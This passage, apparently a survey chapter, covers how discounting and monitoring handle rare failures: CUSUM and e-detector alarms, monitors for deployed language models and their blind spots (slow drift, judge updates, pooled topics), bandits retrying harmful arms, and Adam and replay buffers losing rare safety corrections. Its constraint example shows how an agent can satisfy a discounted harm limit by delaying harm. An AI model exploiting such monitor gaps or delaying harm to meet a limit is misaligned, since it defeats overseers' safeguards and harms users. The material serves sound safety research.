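| 1,000 | 90% | 30 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.3 in 10,000 |

A thousand clean trials are thus compatible with a failure rate 30 times the true one. A program that discounts past trials at γ = 0.999 can't improve on this by running longer, because its discounted count of trials never exceeds 1,000. If it puts this count into the rule, it will report an upper limit of about 30 in 10,000 both after 10,000 clean trials and after ten million.

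### Small samples in human choice

People who learn from experience make a similar mistake. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons, and clicking a button drew an outcome from its gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

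One choice was between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss is slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the description took it, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled the outcomes.

Students in the sampling group drew a median of 15 outcomes per problem, about seven from each gamble. Across all problems, 78% of the students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the example with the large loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected chose to risk it, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Hertwig and colleagues point out that favoring recent draws would make people underweight rare events even in large samples, because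 a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently.

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events, since people may be acting on what they saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error would produce. The distinction hardly matters for a discounted average, which has both problems by construction. In the experiments, "rare" meant any probability up to 20%, which is 2,000 times the probability of the failures considered here.

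### A failure rate that rises

A long memory solves the problem of the steady rate, but it creates another. Suppose that after a million trials at 1 in 10,000, with 100 failures, an update raises the failure rate to 10 in 10,000. After n more trials the lifetime average is, in expectation,

(100 + 0.001n) / (1,000,000 + n)

and this reaches 2 in 10,000, twice the old rate, only when n is 125,000. By then there have been about 125 new failures, more than in the whole million trials before. With a memory length of 10,000 (γ = 0.9999), the expected discounted average is 0.001 − 0.0009γ^n, which doubles after about 1,200 trials.

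That apparent hundredfold improvement is unreliable, because 1,200 trials at the new rate contain only 1.2 failures on average. At this memory length, a single failure adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, so one chance failure is enough to double an estimate that is at the old rate. If the failure rate hadn't changed, an alarm set at double the old rate would still go off about once every 29,000 trials, and the estimate would be above the alarm level about 9% of the time. The alarm is also unreliable after a real change, because about 31% of the time the first 1,200 trials at the new rate contain no failure.

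A short memory makes it hard to see rare failures that happen at a steady rate, but lengthening it makes new failures harder to see, and no intermediate length avoids both problems. With the memory of 500,000 needed to measure the old rate to within a tenth, the expected average takes about 59,000 trials to double after the rate rises. It makes more sense to use a long record to estimate the rate and a separate rule, designed to detect change, to raise the alarm.

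### Control charts

Factories faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1924 Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart, a plot of measurements with limits that trigger an alarm. His version looks at one measurement at a time, so it misses small, lasting shifts. In 1959 S. W. Roberts plotted a discounted average instead. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, worked out how such charts behave when the measurements are normally distributed. The limits are

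target ± L × (standard deviation of the discounted average)

where L is typically around 3. Raising L makes false alarms rarer and real alarms later. The usual way to describe this tradeoff is with the false-alarm interval, the average number of trials before an alarm if nothing ever changes, and the detection delay, the average number of trials between a change and the alarm.

When false alarms are 500 measurements apart on average, a chart with γ = 0.75 detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10.9 measurements, compared with 54.6 for Shewhart's chart. The best memory is about 20 measurements for a shift of half a standard deviation, 7 or 8 for one standard deviation, and 3 for two. The statistician Hunter had suggested choosing the γ that best forecasts past data, an approach similar to the formulas that minimize estimation error. Lucas and Saccucci argue instead that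 the designer should choose γ to guard against possible future shifts, even if the past data contain nothing like them.

When failures are rare, assuming a normal distribution makes these charts' false alarms seem less frequent than they are. With a memory of 10,000 and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an upper limit at L = 3 is about 3.1 times the old rate. Normally distributed scores would produce a false alarm about every 870,000 trials, but because rare failures arrive as isolated jumps, the interval is only about 150,000. Raising the limit to four times the old rate lengthens the interval to about a million trials, but it also slows detection. After the tenfold rise, the expected average takes about 4,100 trials to reach this limit, compared with 1,200 when the alarm is set at double the old rate. The "robust" version of the chart also needs care, because it prevents occasional outliers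 from setting off the alarm. That is sensible for a faulty thermometer, but when monitoring rare failures, the outliers are the events that need to be counted.

### CUSUM for yes-or-no outcomes

E. S. Page proposed a different chart in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which some of the bandit algorithms described earlier use as a change detector. For failures, it compares an acceptable rate p₀ with a bad rate p₁ that the operator wants to catch. Each trial adds to a running total:

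- a failure adds ln(p₁/p₀)
- a clean trial adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative

If the total falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. If it reaches a threshold h, the program gives the alarm.

With p₀ = 1 in 10,000 and p₁ = 10 in 10,000, a failure adds 2.30 to the score and a clean trial subtracts 0.0009, so it takes about 2,560 clean trials to offset one failure. Setting the threshold h at about 5.8 gives a false-alarm interval of a million trials. If the score starts at zero, three failures within about 1,200 trials trigger an alarm. If the failures are more spread out, it takes four or five.

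CUSUM's reset at zero prevents old evidence that all was well from canceling new evidence of failures. Without the reset, the total would fall to about −670 over a million good trials, and at the new failure rate it would take nearly half a million trials to climb back to zero. The lifetime average has the same problem. Unlike a fixed discount, CUSUM has no set memory length. Evidence of a higher failure rate stays in the total until enough trials without failures offset it.

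The chart takes about 4,000 trials on average to detect the tenfold rise, roughly the same as the well-set discounted average. Lucas and Saccucci likewise found that the two kinds of chart performed similarly on normally distributed data. A discounted average can therefore make a decent alarm if its limit allows for chance failures.

### How fast any alarm can be

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, studied which rules react fastest. His measure of delay is a pessimistic one, the average delay for the worst possible timing of the change and the worst possible results before it. When false alarms are very rare, no method can have a shorter delay than about

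ln(A) / D

where A is the false-alarm interval and D is the KL divergence between the new and old distributions, which equals the average amount that a trial at the new rate adds to the CUSUM total before any reset. In the example, D is 0.001 × 2.30 − 0.999 × 0.0009, or about 0.0014. For one false alarm per million trials, ln(A) is 13.8 and the limit is about 9,850 trials.

CUSUM appears to beat this limit by more than half because the formula is asymptotic. It gives the right growth as A increases without bound, but leaves out constants that matter when A is a million. Only about 100 failures occur in a million trials at the old rate, so there are far fewer opportunities for a false alarm than the formula allows for. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) extend the limit to cases where neither distribution is known exactly, and their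 version is also asymptotic. They also report that George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when both rates are known. The true minimum in this example is therefore the 4,000 trials that CUSUM takes.

The formula predicts more reliably how the delay grows. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, at one per billion trials, adds only about 4,900 trials to the delay. Small changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate only doubles, to 2 in 10,000, the best CUSUM chart with one false alarm per million trials takes about 67,000 trials to detect the change. About 13 failures occur before the alarm, compared with about four when the rate rises tenfold. Passive monitoring can detect a change only after some failures have happened, which is a reason to search for failures actively as well.

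### Alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm interval

The threshold of 5.8 is right only if the old failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and trials are independent. Neither is likely in a real service, where users react to earlier answers. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to guarantee a false-alarm interval under weaker assumptions.

An e-detector is a running score M that is never negative. As long as nothing has changed, the average value of M when the program stops is at most the average number of trials so far, even if the stopping rule depends on the data. If the program raises an alarm as soon as M reaches A, then M is at least A at that moment, so the average number of trials before a false alarm is also at least A.

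A likelihood ratio supplies a suitable score. In the example, call the ratio R. It is 10 for a failure and about 0.9991 for a clean trial. There are two standard updates:

- CUSUM type: M ← R × max(M, 1)
- Shiryaev–Roberts type: M ← R × (M + 1)

The first is the CUSUM chart without the logarithm. The second adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change instead of keeping only the strongest. Both guarantees hold as long as the failure rate stays at or below 1 in 10,000, even if it varies over time or depends on earlier results.

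For a guaranteed interval of a million trials, both versions give the alarm at M = 1,000,000. The CUSUM type has to climb there from about 1, which takes about 9,800 trials after the tenfold rise. If the old rate is a constant 1 in 10,000, its false-alarm interval is about three billion trials, far longer than the guarantee requires. The Shiryaev–Roberts type settles at about 1,110 during long stretches without failures, and three or four failures close together can then push it past the threshold. It detects the same rise in under 5,000 trials, so Shin and colleagues recommend it when the guarantee is the only way to set the threshold.

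The operator also has to guess the new rate, but can cover several guesses by averaging e-detectors, because the average is also an e-detector. A program could run three, designed for rates of 3, 10 and 30 in 10,000, and give the alarm when their average reaches a million. The average is at least a third of the largest, so the alarm sounds by the time any one of them reaches three million. In the tenfold example, waiting for the best-suited detector to reach three million instead of one million adds about 800 trials.

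Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with eight seasons of basketball scores. With a guaranteed false-alarm interval of 1,000 games, the detector found that the Cleveland Cavaliers had improved during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

### Monitors for language models

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring a deployed language model the way a factory monitors a production process. The operator picks a score for each interaction, such as whether the answer was unsafe or the model refused, estimates how the score normally behaves, and runs a change detector on it. An alarm could lead to human review or the suspension of a feature. The article contains no experiments.

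*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual way to detect a change as repeating a standard significance test on a rolling window after every new result. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows over thousands of tests. In Li's experiments, this method gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In the streams that did change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

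Automatic failure counts usually rely on a second language model as judge, so a sudden rise in failures may only mean that the judge's provider has updated it. Li addresses this problem by keeping a fixed set of answers with human ratings and having the judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so a shift in their scores has to come from the judge. A sequential test checks for such a shift, with a limit on the probability that it ever gives a false alarm. In 60 runs with a real update to the judge, the method detected the change every time and never attributed it to the product.

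Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm is stricter than limiting how often false alarms occur. Shin and colleagues note that under the stricter limit, the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so it may be better to accept an occasional false alarm in a service that runs for years.

Li also tested drops in quality confined to a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder drop, while one with a separate test for each topic did. Separate tests should also help detect failures that occur only in one kind of request. Suppose that 1% of requests are about medication and that their failure rate rises from 1 to 10 in 10,000. The overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.09 in 10,000, which a pooled chart would take an extremely long time to detect. A separate chart for medication needs about 4,000 requests on that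 topic, or 400,000 in total, which is slow but feasible for a large service. However, Li's results don't show that a monitor would catch rare failures quickly. The scores measured general quality, and the judge update shifted them by 0.03 to 0.07, whereas a rise from 1 to 10 failures in 10,000 shifts an average by only 0.0009.

Other recent monitors look for failures within a single run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well monitors predict training-run failures, using 100 failed and 200 healthy runs. With one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of the failures. This excludes a monitor based on a measure that was also used to label many of the failures. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) runs CUSUM on how surprising an agent's behavior is compared with healthy runs. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted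 Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cautions that a detector can be statistically valid without finding real errors, or useful without a statistical guarantee.

All of these charts need a baseline, and an AI system that keeps learning may not have a stable one. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated groups of language-model agents that learned from one another. A chart with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms over ordinary learning. A chart whose baseline came from the last 200 steps avoided those alarms but could miss a sufficiently slow harmful change, and they conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff. For example, suppose a failure rate doubles every 100,000 trials and the baseline is a discounted average with a memory of 10,000 trials. The current rate is then never more than about 7% above the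 baseline's expected value, even after half a million trials, when failures are 32 times as common as at the start.

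## How discounting can hide or repeat harmful events

A monitor with a short memory may miss harm, but it doesn't cause any. The risk is greater when discounted data also guide a learner's actions or training. A bandit may retry an arm that has already caused harm, an optimizer may shrink a rare but important correction, and a replay buffer may drop the record of an accident. Discounting future rewards can also hide harm, because it gives little weight to accidents that happen long after the action that caused them.

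Researchers have proved parts of this and shown other parts in experiments on games and small problems. None of the main studies documents a harmful event in a production system, so any link to real accidents is an inference.

### A bandit that retries a harmful arm

Suppose a program has two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5, the harmful arm pays 0, and neither ever changes. The program runs discounted UCB with γ = 0.999 and an exploration constant ξ of 0.5. Its discounted counts settle where the two indexes are equal:

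0.5 + √(2 ln 1,000 / Nₛ) = 0 + √(2 ln 1,000 / Nₕ)

where Nₛ is the count for the safe arm and Nₕ the count for the harmful one. The counts add up to 1,000, which gives about 964 for the safe arm and 36 for the harmful one. The program therefore plays the harmful arm about once every 28 rounds, or 36,000 times in a million rounds.

UCB-1, which uses the same formula with undiscounted counts, also makes about 36 harmful plays in its first 1,000 rounds, but only about 72 more in the next 999,000. Discounted UCB makes more harmful plays over the full run because it has to repeat its exploration in each of the run's thousand memory lengths.

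| γ | Memory length | Harmful plays in memory | Harmful plays in a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 13.5 | 135,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 36 | 36,000 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 62 | 6,200 |
| 1 (UCB-1) | all rounds | 108 | 108 |

Sliding-window UCB with a window of 1,000 rounds makes about 11,000 harmful plays, fewer than discounted UCB makes, because its bonus is half the size.

Giving harm a larger penalty helps less than one might expect. The proofs for discounted UCB assume that rewards lie in a known range, and the bonus has to grow in proportion to that range. A larger penalty widens the range, so it increases exploration along with the gap between the arms. Even if the gap is as wide as the whole range, the program makes about 11,000 harmful plays in a million rounds.

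A designer could ignore the proofs, leave the bonus unchanged and score each harmful play as −10. The number of harmful plays then falls to about 450, and a score of −100 still leaves about 150. The bonus of an unplayed arm grows exponentially with time, so multiplying the penalty by ten adds only a few thousand rounds to the wait between plays. UCB-1 would play an arm scored at −10 only once in a million rounds.

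Retrying the harmful arm lets the learner discover whether it has improved. If the arm became safe and started to give a reward of 1, discounted UCB would usually try it within 28 rounds. Around round one million, UCB-1 tries it only about once every 110,000 rounds. The √T lower bound described earlier means that no learner can keep the losses from retrying and from missed improvements both small. However, the bound measures these losses only in reward, and it applies to learners that can find out about an arm only by playing it. It gives no reason to retry an arm if the operator already knows from other evidence that it is dangerous.

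These counts were calculated from the published formulas, and nobody has measured them in a running service. The same reasoning applies to ParetoBandit, the router that raises a model's bonus while it is idle. ParetoBandit could return to a model that had given harmful answers, although its limit on the bonus would reduce the risk.

### How Adam can shrink a rare correction

Discounting also affects training through the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters. For each batch of examples, training computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

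Adam, the most widely used optimizer for language models, keeps two discounted averages for each parameter. One is an average m of past gradients, with a discount factor called β₁. The other is an average v of their squares, with a discount factor called β₂. Each step is

learning rate × m / √v

Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for parameters with very different gradients. The usual defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v has a memory length of 1,000 steps.

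*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2018) gives a simple problem in which Adam's discounting of past gradients goes wrong. The single parameter, x, must stay between −1 and 1. Every third step has a gradient C, greater than 2, which pushes x toward −1. The other steps have a gradient of −1, which pushes x toward +1. Over each cycle, C outweighs the other two gradients, so the best value of x is −1. But with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²), Adam ends at +1, the worst value in the range.

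The case C = 3, where β₂ is 0.1, shows why. Once v settles into a cycle, the steps are as follows, in units of the learning rate.

| Step in the cycle | Gradient | v | Adam | Adam with the largest v so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 toward −1 | 1.05 toward −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 toward +1 | 0.35 toward +1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 toward +1 | 0.35 toward +1 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.68 toward +1 | 0.35 toward −1 |

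The large gradient enters v immediately, so Adam divides it by a large number. By the next step, little of it remains in v, so Adam divides the small gradients by much smaller numbers. The push in the correct direction is three times as strong as each push in the wrong direction, but the resulting steps are nearly the same size.

A β₂ of 0.1 is far lower than the values used in practice, but Reddi and colleagues also prove that for every fixed β₂ below 1 and every β₁ below √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails in this way. They prove a similar result for gradients that arrive at random, so the failure doesn't depend on a regular cycle.

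With the default β₂ of 0.999, the large gradients have to be much rarer. Suppose β₁ is still 0, and a gradient of 15,000 arrives once every 5,000 steps, with gradients of −1 in between. Each large gradient is about three times the size of the small ones between it and the next combined. Adam moves x by about 32 times the learning rate in the right direction when the large gradient arrives, then by about 47 times the learning rate in the wrong direction before the next one.

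With the default settings, a single gradient can also move a parameter by at most about 32 times the learning rate in total, however large the gradient is. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common for language models, the limit is about 5.8 times. If a rare failure contributes a gradient in only one step out of 1,000, small gradients that all point the other way could move the parameter by several hundred times the learning rate before the failure appears again. In real training, small gradients are noisy and partly cancel, so they would rarely move it that far.

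### AMSGrad and its limits

Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified optimizer, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest value √v has reached so far. As the last column of the table shows, all three gradients then have the same divisor, so the large one outweighs the other two and x moves toward −1. They proved that AMSGrad's average loss approaches that of the best fixed parameters when the loss functions are convex, or bowl-shaped. In their preliminary tests on common machine learning problems, AMSGrad did about as well as Adam or better.

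AMSGrad permanently records how large the gradients have been, but not which errors they corrected. If a rare failure never appears in training again, AMSGrad does not stop later updates from undoing the correction. It only ensures that a rare gradient gets its fair weight on the steps when it appears.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *AdaX*, found that AMSGrad can fail too. In their example, the gradients point in the right direction but shrink steadily as training approaches the best value. Beyond that value the loss is flat, so a method that overshoots gets no gradient to bring it back. They show that, for any β₂ below 1, the gradients can shrink at a rate that keeps v rising until the overshoot. The current v is then always the largest so far, so AMSGrad takes the same steps as Adam and also overshoots. Their optimizer, AdaX, reverses the usual discounting by giving older squared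 gradients slightly more weight than recent ones.

A less drastic option is to let the memory lengthen as training goes on. In *The Role of Memory in Stochastic Optimization*, Orvieto, Kohler and Lucchi (2019) study ways to weight each gradient by when it arrived relative to the length of the run. In one version, a gradient from halfway through training always has a quarter of the newest one's weight. By contrast, with an ordinary discount of 0.999 per step, a gradient from halfway through a 10,000-step run has only 0.7% of the newest one's weight. They use the same idea to give a variant of Adam a longer memory for squared gradients.

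### Whether the problem arises in practice

Adam remained popular after the counterexample, and it works well in most training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, attribute this to the order in which the problem and the settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues choose β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails with those values, whereas people who train networks have a fixed problem and can adjust β₁ and β₂ to suit it.

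For a fixed problem, Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₂ is above a threshold and β₁ is below √β₂. In general, it settles near a point where the average gradient is zero. If every batch's gradient is zero at that point, Adam reaches it exactly. They also prove that if β₂ is too low, Adam can diverge to infinity on some problems. The range of settings that can cause this divergence grows with the number of batches in the dataset.

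*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of this work, uses the theory to recommend a higher β₂ for smaller batches. It cites results for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, in which the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. At batch sizes of 64 and 2,048, these settings give memory lengths of about 64,000 and 41,000 training examples, which are similar even though the memory lengths in steps differ by a factor of 50.

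The theorem doesn't prove that the β₂ values in current use are high enough. It guarantees convergence if 1 − β₂ is below a constant divided by the fifth power of the number of batches. With 100 batches, that limit is a ten-billionth of the constant. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this condition is the weakest possible, and β₂ = 0.95 evidently worked for GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek. Those results are good evidence about average loss but much weaker evidence about whether a model retains a lesson that appears in one example out of a million, because forgetting it would barely change the average.

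A longer optimizer memory also causes problems when the training objective changes. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) examines this in reinforcement learning, where a network's training targets often change abruptly. Suppose all gradients suddenly become much larger. The average of gradients, m, adjusts within about ten steps, but the average of squared gradients, v, needs about a thousand. Adam therefore scales its steps using a value of v that is still too small, which makes the steps too large. According to the paper's formula, the first step is about √10 (roughly 3.2) times the intended size, and the steps peak at about 6.6 times the intended size some 12 steps after the change.

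Old averages can still hold useful information after the objective changes, so discarding them can hurt performance. Adam normally corrects its averages for starting at zero, and this correction fades as training goes on. Whenever the target changed, Ellis and colleagues kept both averages but reset the step count that controls the correction. On ten Atari games, this raised a DQN agent's score from 28.8% of human performance with ordinary Adam to 65.7%. Resetting the averages as well gave only 23.5%.

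AMSGrad has the opposite weakness. If gradients shrink to a hundredth of their former size after a change, Adam takes tiny steps only until v adjusts. AMSGrad keeps dividing by the old maximum, so its steps stay at about a hundredth of the intended size.

The mathematics of Adam's failure is well established, as is the fact that suitable settings often avoid it. None of these papers tests whether an AI system becomes more harmful because its optimizer gave too little weight to a rare safety example. That could happen, but it remains an inference from the mathematics.

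### Accidents that leave the replay buffer

A replay buffer can lose all record of an accident. Suppose a buffer holds the last million steps, and the agent trains on 32 random entries after each step. An accident is sampled about 32 times on average before the buffer drops it. If the agent has learned to avoid that kind of accident, the buffer gets no new examples, and a million steps after the last one, the training data contain no evidence that the accident is bad.

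Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope and moves left or right each turn. Being higher up earns more reward, but a player who goes too far right falls off, which counts as a catastrophe, as does going too far left. A good policy only has to move left above a certain height and right below it.

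A DQN agent quickly learned such a policy and stopped falling. After further training, it always moved right and started to fall again. From the rewards of ordinary turns near the top, the agent learns to treat higher as better, which draws it toward the edge, and without recent falls in the data, nothing corrects this. In Cart-Pole, where an agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, DQN also settled into a constant rate of catastrophes.

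Lipton and colleagues attribute this to catastrophes leaving the buffer, but they didn't compare buffer sizes, so their experiments don't isolate this cause. Sampling catastrophic states more often during training didn't improve on ordinary DQN, though it should have helped if the only problem were training too rarely on past catastrophes. They suggest that the agent also needs warning about the states that lead up to a catastrophe.

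Their own method, intrinsic fear, provides that warning through a second network:

1. After a catastrophe, the program copies the last few states before it into a danger buffer. The number of states is called the fear radius. Earlier states from the same episode go into a safe buffer.
2. The second network learns to predict whether a state is dangerous, from batches that are half danger states and half safe ones.
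3. When the agent estimates the value of an action, the program subtracts the predicted danger of the next state, multiplied by a constant λ.

The danger buffer never drops anything, which is practical because catastrophes are rare and the buffer stays small. Half of each batch is danger states, however much ordinary experience the agent accumulates, so the agent keeps learning from them throughout training.

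In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a longer fear radius. With a radius of five moves, the second network's warning sometimes came too late to save the pole, and a radius of 20 worked much better.

Results on the Atari games were mixed. With every lost life treated as a catastrophe, intrinsic fear raised the score and reduced the number of catastrophes in Asteroids. In Freeway, the agent with intrinsic fear learned to play, while DQN scored nothing within the time limit. In Seaquest, it scored more than DQN but had about the same rate of catastrophes. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points.

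Intrinsic fear provably lowers the achievable average reward by at most λε if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters danger states at most a fraction ε of the time. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005. The proof assumes a perfect danger predictor. According to a second theorem, the loss from prediction errors shrinks as the predictor gets more data.

### Forgetting without a buffer

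A larger buffer wouldn't prevent every relapse, because a network can forget through changes to its weights alone. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) found strong evidence of this in Pong. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle came close to the bottom of the screen, and penalized it by more than the agent could earn in an episode. The agent used A3C, an algorithm that trains on fresh experience and doesn't need a replay buffer.

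Penalties alone reduced the catastrophes to a low rate but never to zero. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent attempted catastrophic actions while a safeguard blocked each one before it took effect. They varied whether the network trained normally or was frozen, and whether the agent chose actions randomly or always took the action the network rated highest.

| Training | Choice of action | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
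|---|---|---|---|
| Continues | Random, by the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Continues | Always the highest-rated | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Frozen | Random, by the network's probabilities | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Frozen | Always the highest-rated | 0 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's choices made the attempts more frequent while training continued, so random choices had not caused them. The rate fell only when training stopped. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Further training evidently changed the weights in ways that sometimes undid what the agent had learned about the danger.

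The catastrophe in this toy problem carried an immediate penalty, and the agent could always avoid it at the last moment, so discounting future rewards can't explain the relapses. Even an infinitely long replay buffer wouldn't have helped A3C, because the algorithm doesn't use one.

### Newer evidence on forgetting

Intrinsic fear dates from 2016, and both papers tested older agents with small networks on simple games. More recent work supports part of the explanation, but it measures different things.

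In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), simulated cars learned a series of parking tasks, starting with perpendicular parking and switching to diagonal parking after 500,000 steps. Two of the agents, PPO and Drama, got worse at perpendicular parking after the switch. SAC, which had a buffer of a million steps, kept its performance as long as the buffer held enough examples of earlier tasks. This fits the claim that dropping old experience leads to forgetting. But the agents differ in more than their buffers, and the study measured successful parking, not how often the cars repeated an accident.

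*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) reserved 10% of a SAC agent's buffer for old experience that new data could never overwrite. This worked well in those tests, but earlier studies had found that protecting memories worked poorly with SAC when an agent learned many tasks in sequence. The approach is also hard to use with PPO, which can become unstable when it trains on data from an old policy.

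*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) also builds on intrinsic fear. It gave an agent a memory of dangerous sequences supplied by someone else, and the agent learned to avoid fatal states in a simulated street. The aim was to teach avoidance without direct experience, so the work doesn't establish how quickly an agent forgets.

Some language-model safety training also uses buffers that discard failures by age. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains a model to recover when its reasoning becomes unsafe. When the model makes such a mistake, the program stores the question and the reasoning up to the earliest unsafe point, and later has the model practice continuing safely from there. The buffer has a fixed capacity, and once it is full, each new mistake replaces the oldest one. The method deliberately discards the oldest mistakes because those made by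 a much earlier version of the model may be unlike those the current version makes.

The drawback is the same as in Adventure Seeker. If the model stops making one kind of mistake but continues to make others, the new mistakes gradually push every example of the old kind out of the buffer. Further training could then bring the old mistake back, with no practice to counter it. This is an inference from the design. If the detector caught the relapse, new examples would enter the buffer, but only after the mistake had happened again.

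### Harm that comes late

The future discount makes an agent give less weight to future accidents, but it doesn't erase evidence about past ones. Saunders and colleagues used a common future discount, 0.99 per step, for their Pong agent. At that rate, an accident 500 steps away has about 0.7% (0.99^500) of the weight of an immediate one.

| Steps until the harm | Weight at 0.99 | Weight at 0.999 | Weight at 0.9999 |
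|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.7% | 61% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that maximizes its discounted reward will take an action that gains 1 now and loses 150 after 500 steps. It will do so even if it predicts the loss exactly, because the discounted loss is less than 1. How serious this is depends on what a step is. Most board games end in fewer than 500 steps, but for a language model that treats each token as a step, 500 steps may be less than a page of text.

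Designers sometimes try to prevent harm with a constraint that is separate from the reward. Each harmful event has a cost, and the agent must keep the expected total below a limit. If the costs carry the same future discount as the rewards, the constraint is

expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d

where cₖ is the cost k steps from now and d is the limit. Suppose γ is 0.99, each harmful event costs 1, and the designer sets d to 0.01, hoping to allow at most a 1% chance of harm. Consider three policies:

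- One has a 2% chance of causing harm on the first step and is safe afterward. Its discounted cost is 0.02, so it breaks the limit.
- Another is certain to cause harm after 500 steps. Its discounted cost is 0.0066, so it satisfies the limit.
- A third has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of causing harm on every step, forever. Its discounted cost is exactly 0.01, so it is allowed, although it will cause about 100 harmful events in a million steps.

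The limit thus controls harm in roughly the first few hundred steps. The agent can also comply by delaying harm, without becoming safer. Moving an event from step 100 to step 500 reduces how much it counts toward the limit by a factor of about 56.

Reapplying the limit at every step would catch the delayed harm once it was about 458 steps away. That is early enough if the agent can still change course, but not if an earlier action has already made the harm unavoidable, such as deleting the only backup long before anyone needs it.

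Training reasoning models can involve a related tradeoff. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) train models to reason more briefly by discounting the reward for a correct answer according to how many reasoning tokens come before it. They prove that for any finite set of policies, a future discount close enough to 1 preserves the highest success rate and favors the shortest reasoning that achieves it. They also give an example in which a lower value favors a quicker policy that fails more often.

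How close to 1 the discount has to be depends on the case. Suppose careful reasoning takes 2,000 tokens and succeeds 99.9% of the time, while quicker reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and succeeds 99% of the time. With a future discount of 0.99999 per token, careful reasoning is worth 0.979 and quicker reasoning 0.980. Training would favor quicker reasoning, even though it fails ten times as often.

Ayoub and colleagues shortened the reasoning substantially while keeping accuracy on math problems about the same. This shows that reasoning can be shortened without a loss of accuracy large enough for such tests to measure. As the detection arithmetic above implies, these tests would miss a change from one failure in 100,000 to one in 10,000. They also don't test whether shorter reasoning reduces safety.

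### Dilution without discounting

A rare harm can also have little effect on an ordinary average, which gives every past reward equal weight. Suppose an arm normally pays 0.6, but once in 10,000 plays it does serious harm, which the designer scores as −100. The harm lowers the arm's mean to about 0.59. If the safe alternative pays 0.55, a program with a complete record of every play will still rank the harmful arm higher, and its estimate is correct given those scores. The two arms would have equal means only if the designer scored the harm at about −500.

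In this example, discounting makes the program react more to each harmful play than a lifetime average would. With γ = 0.999 and regular play, the estimate is usually close to 0.6, and one harmful play lowers it to about 0.5. The program then switches to the safe arm until the harmful arm's bonus has grown enough for the program to try it again. With a lifetime average over 100,000 plays, the same event lowers the estimate by only 0.001, and the program keeps playing the harmful arm.

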